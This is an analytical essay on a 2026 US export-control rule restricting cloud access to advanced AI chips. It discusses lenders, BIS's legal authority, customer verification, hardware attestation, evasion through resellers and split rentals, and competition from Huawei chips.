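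The penalties should worry an established cloud company much more than a shell company that plans to close in a year. BIS could put a company involved in evasion on its Entity List, which would cut it off from American technology, or temporarily ban exports to it. A cloud company that depends on Nvidia would be risking its whole business for one customer. At $2 per chip per hour, a customer renting 758 H100s brings in about $13 million a year.

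### Why lenders care about the tenants

The rule affects whether lenders are repaid, although BIS gave them no new duty to inspect data centres. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) warns lenders that a late or refused licence could delay a project, remove a major customer or reduce the value of the collateral.

Suppose a bank is considering a loan to a data centre that rents out 4,000 chips for $70 million a year. The loan payments would be $50 million a year. A Chinese company rents 1,600 of the chips for $28 million. If BIS refuses a licence and the data centre drops that customer, its revenue falls to $42 million and it can't make the payments until it rents the chips to someone else. The bank therefore has a reason to ask about the customer before lending.

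Katten suggests that lenders add export checks to their underwriting and treat a breach as a default on the loan. Dechert recommends that lenders have the right to new information when the borrower's customers or owners change. These conditions could be powerful, because a data centre may find it harder to replace a lender than an insurer. Lenders may also be liable, since a long-standing part of the export regulations forbids anyone from financing a controlled item while knowing that a violation has happened or is about to happen.

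A lender's interest still differs from BIS's. As long as the Chinese customer pays on time and nobody notices the breach, the loan is safer with that customer than without it. A bank that learns of a breach halfway through a loan might prefer to have the tenant quietly replaced than to make a report that could lead to the data centre losing its chips. Lenders are therefore more useful for screening tenants at the start than for reporting them later.

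### Did BIS have the authority?

BIS's old advice, issued in 2009 and confirmed in 2014, was that cloud computing was outside the export rules, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let it regulate access through the cloud. The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, but it has not become law.

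WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the authority for every part of the rule. If existing law already let BIS regulate remote access, Congress would probably not have needed to pass a bill. BIS can answer that agencies often ask for legislation to settle doubts about their authority, and that it is still regulating hardware. It has long controlled exports based on how the buyer will use them, and it calls the new rule "a logical extension of existing controls".

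This argument is fairly strong for new shipments, because the supplier is exporting a physical chip and BIS is asking how the recipient will use it. It is weaker for chips that have been in a Malaysian building since 2024 and have not changed owner. The export regulations help BIS here because they already define a transfer within a country to include a change in the item's end use. But a court might doubt that a chip's end use changes whenever a new customer logs in. WilmerHale also notes that BIS does not identify which prohibition the existing data centres would violate if they continued without a licence after 90 days.

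Since October 2023, BIS rules have required a licence for chips exported "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS now also maintains that this requirement always covered a data centre abroad if a Chinese company bought the chips, even indirectly, or used more than half of the computing. It advises companies that broke the requirement to report themselves. The National Law Review mocks the idea that the ban had existed all along without anyone noticing.

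In May 2025 BIS warned that supplying chips to cloud providers that train models for Chinese companies was a red flag for weapons or military-intelligence uses, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. A provider could reasonably have concluded from this that ordinary commercial training was allowed. A data centre that applies for a licence by February may have to reveal several years of business that BIS now considers illegal, so some may prefer to drop the customer and say nothing.

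A successful lawsuit looks unlikely in the near term. The export-control statute exempts BIS from most ordinary court review of agency decisions, and a company that sued would still need BIS's approval for other chips. Politics may matter more than litigation. BIS has to enforce the rule but may not have wanted it in this form. BIS (2026) announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government.

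### What a provider can check

A provider can check a customer's identity and ownership as a chip exporter would, and customers can use shell companies to deceive either one. Holland & Knight reads the rule as requiring suppliers to ask about control as well as ownership, so a Chinese investor with 20% of the shares and the power to appoint the board could matter. A start-up that moves its headquarters from Shanghai to Singapore and has no Chinese parent is a harder case, and providers will probably disagree about it.

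The provider knows the chip-hours from its own billing records, but the total FLOP also depends on how efficiently the customer's software used the chips. At 30% to 50% of peak performance, 1,000 H100s would perform between 0.8 and 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 30 days. This estimate is precise enough to tell whether a customer exceeded a limit ten times higher or lower, but not to settle a dispute over a few per cent.

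Heim and colleagues rely on patterns in network traffic and chip use to distinguish training a model from running a finished one, which is called inference. In a large training run, hundreds or thousands of chips work in step for days or weeks, constantly exchanging results and saving copies of the model at intervals. Inference usually uses smaller groups of chips, and the load varies with the number of users.

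Distinguishing training from inference has become less reliable as training methods have changed. In reinforcement learning, a model produces large numbers of answers, and the developer's software scores them and adjusts the model. Much of this work is inference, although its purpose is training. The distinction matters less under the November rule than in schemes aimed only at training, because the rule's limit covers both training and inference.

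Some data-centre companies see far less. A customer may rent an entire building and install its own servers, so the landlord sees little more than the building's electricity use and its outside network connection. The landlord can estimate the number of chips from the power they draw. To learn more, it would need the tenant's cooperation or a right to inspect in the lease. Katten recommends audit rights, the right to suspend service, and contract terms that forbid resale.

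The customer's purpose is still the hardest thing to establish, since a company that designs drones for farmers may do much the same computing as one that designs them for an army. The November rule mostly avoids this problem by basing its requirements on who the customer is. Only the exemption for recommender systems depends on purpose, and a provider applying it would have to make sure that chips rented to rank videos were not also used to train a chatbot.

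### Proving what ran on a chip

Hardware attestation could help check a customer's declaration. When the machine starts, it computes a short digital fingerprint of its software. The chip signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the manufacturer built in, and a verifier compares the fingerprint with that of an approved program. A match shows which program the machine loaded.

Confidential computing uses hardware to keep a customer's data encrypted or isolated while the chip is processing it, so that even the provider's staff can't read it. Nvidia has offered this since the H100. On its own, confidential computing makes misuse harder to spot, because the provider sees even less than before.

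The two are more useful together. A customer and a regulator could agree on a program that trains a model and reports only a few facts, such as total FLOP and model size. The chip would prove it was running the agreed program, and the customer's data would stay secret. A provider could verify a recommender system this way if the approved software could only rank existing items.

But most training software is general-purpose. The same program could train a model on medical records or on missile telemetry, so the reporting program would also have to examine the data, and someone would have to decide in advance what counted as suspicious. The proof also covers only the chips that take part, so a customer could run an approved program on one cluster and do forbidden work on another.

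Attestation works best when the provider is honest and the suspicion falls on the customer. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed in 2025 that someone with physical access to a server could extract attestation keys from its processors. The data centre's operator has that access, but a cloud customer does not. A government that suspects the operator would need to protect the hardware against tampering or send its own inspectors.

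### Several providers, resellers and privacy

A customer that rents 700 H100s from each of three unrelated companies has 2,100 chips, almost three times the limit, but each provider sees an account below the limit. BIS adds up linked data centres, but these providers do not know about the customer's other rentals. If the customer pooled the chips with its own software, BIS might argue that the customer had linked the sites. BIS would still have trouble proving that any of the providers knew about the link.

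Splitting a large training run across sites slows it down, but researchers are finding ways to train with less communication between sites, so this protection may weaken. It hardly exists for inference, because each copy of a model can answer its own users, and it matters little whether the copies are in the same country.

The obvious remedy is a central register of large customers. Providers would be reluctant to show their customer lists to competitors, but they could send the lists to BIS, which would add up each customer's compute across providers. BIS already asks for the customer's name and TPP when someone uses the recommender exemption. It could ask for the same information about every customer from the listed countries with more than, say, 100 chips. Providers would then report smaller rentals without needing a licence for them.

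Resellers can also hide the user from the cloud provider. A large provider may rent chips to a broker, which rents them to a second broker, which rents them to the user. Each may hold a signed promise from the next, much like the attestations for Russian oil. But a cloud provider has an advantage over an oil insurer because the computing happens on its own machines. Even if it does not know the user's name, it can see that one job is using 1,000 chips, and it could refuse to run any job of that size until the broker identifies the user.

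Privacy law is only a limited obstacle to these checks. They use names, ownership records and bills, not the customer's files. European data-protection law covers information about people rather than companies, so it protects the names of individual owners and directors. A German provider can't justify collecting those names by citing a legal duty under American law, because only duties under European or national law count. It could probably rely instead on its legitimate interest in keeping its supply of chips, if it collected no more than it needed.

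Chinese law may cause more trouble because it forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign law-enforcement bodies without official permission. A customer might cite this rule to avoid answering questions about its owners. The supplier would then have a warning sign it could not resolve, so it would have to apply for a licence or refuse the sale. That outcome is acceptable to BIS, but it is harder on honest customers whose government won't let them answer.

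### Small jobs and published models

The limit does little about dangerous work that needs few chips. At 40% of peak speed, 100 H100s can perform 10^23 FLOP in a month, enough to reach the 2023 executive order's reporting level for biological models. Stealing passwords or writing malicious software with an existing model can take far less computation. BIS could lower the limit, but a licence requirement at 100 chips would cover many ordinary businesses and add to the work of an already understaffed agency.

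Providers could still check the identity of smaller customers without involving BIS, as banks do for people with small balances. That would deter some criminals and leave evidence for investigators. For biological weapons, a company that makes DNA to order is probably a better place to intervene, because it can inspect the sequence itself, whereas a cloud provider sees only that someone is using a modest number of chips.

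Published models weaken the control too, because a company can download their weights and skip the most expensive part of the work. The November rule also removed the AI Diffusion Rule's control on exporting model weights, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), though BIS had never enforced that control.

The user still needs compute to run the model, and BIS counts that too. A model that uses 100 billion of its parameters (the numbers that make up a model) for each token, or piece of a word, needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token. If inference uses only 10% of the chips' peak speed, the 758 H100s that the limit allows could process roughly 33 billion tokens a day, enough for around 3,000 AI agents using ten million tokens each. The limit would therefore restrict a company serving hundreds of millions of people, but not a capable group of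 hackers.

It is also unclear how the rule treats customers who rent chips to develop a model and publish it. The indirect-access provision covers customers that provide models to Chinese companies. A French laboratory that posts its weights online, for example, makes them available to everyone, including those companies. If BIS counted that as providing a model, much open research on rented chips abroad could need a licence. Otherwise, a Chinese company could benefit from a model it would not have been allowed to commission.

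### Foreign clouds and Chinese chips

The rule still applies when a customer moves to a provider outside the United States. American law covers the chip wherever it is located, and this includes many chips made abroad with American technology, even when they are built into foreign servers. A cloud company in Dubai or Jakarta with Nvidia chips therefore has the same duties as one in London.

Enforcing those duties is harder. BIS has few officers abroad and depends on governments that may want the investment more than the controls. It has threatened import restrictions and tighter limits on chips for countries that tolerate evasion. Malaysia seems to be responding to the general pressure. Its trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. The power figures would help reveal undeclared chips.

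A data centre that used only Chinese chips would be harder for BIS to reach. Huawei's Ascend chips are the main alternative. In May 2025 BIS warned that using them anywhere in the world risked breaking American export rules, because Huawei may have made them with American technology without permission. The warning probably discourages cloud companies that also want to buy from Nvidia, but it is unlikely to discourage a Chinese company working in China.

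Huawei is limited more by how many chips it can make than by how fast they are. Its Ascend 910C is rated at about four-fifths as many operations per second as an H100, and Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 in one machine, though it uses much more electricity. But Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Chinese factories lack the most advanced chipmaking machines, which the United States and its allies refuse to sell them, and high-speed memory is also in short supply.

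Russia assembled its shadow fleet in months, largely by buying old tankers. China can't buy an advanced chip industry the same way, so cloud providers with Nvidia hardware are likely to remain useful gatekeepers for longer than the oil insurers were. The rule gives Chinese companies another reason to order from Huawei, but Beijing was already pushing them to do so by restricting imports of the H200. Even if Huawei's output grew tenfold, it would still be well under half of Nvidia's current output.
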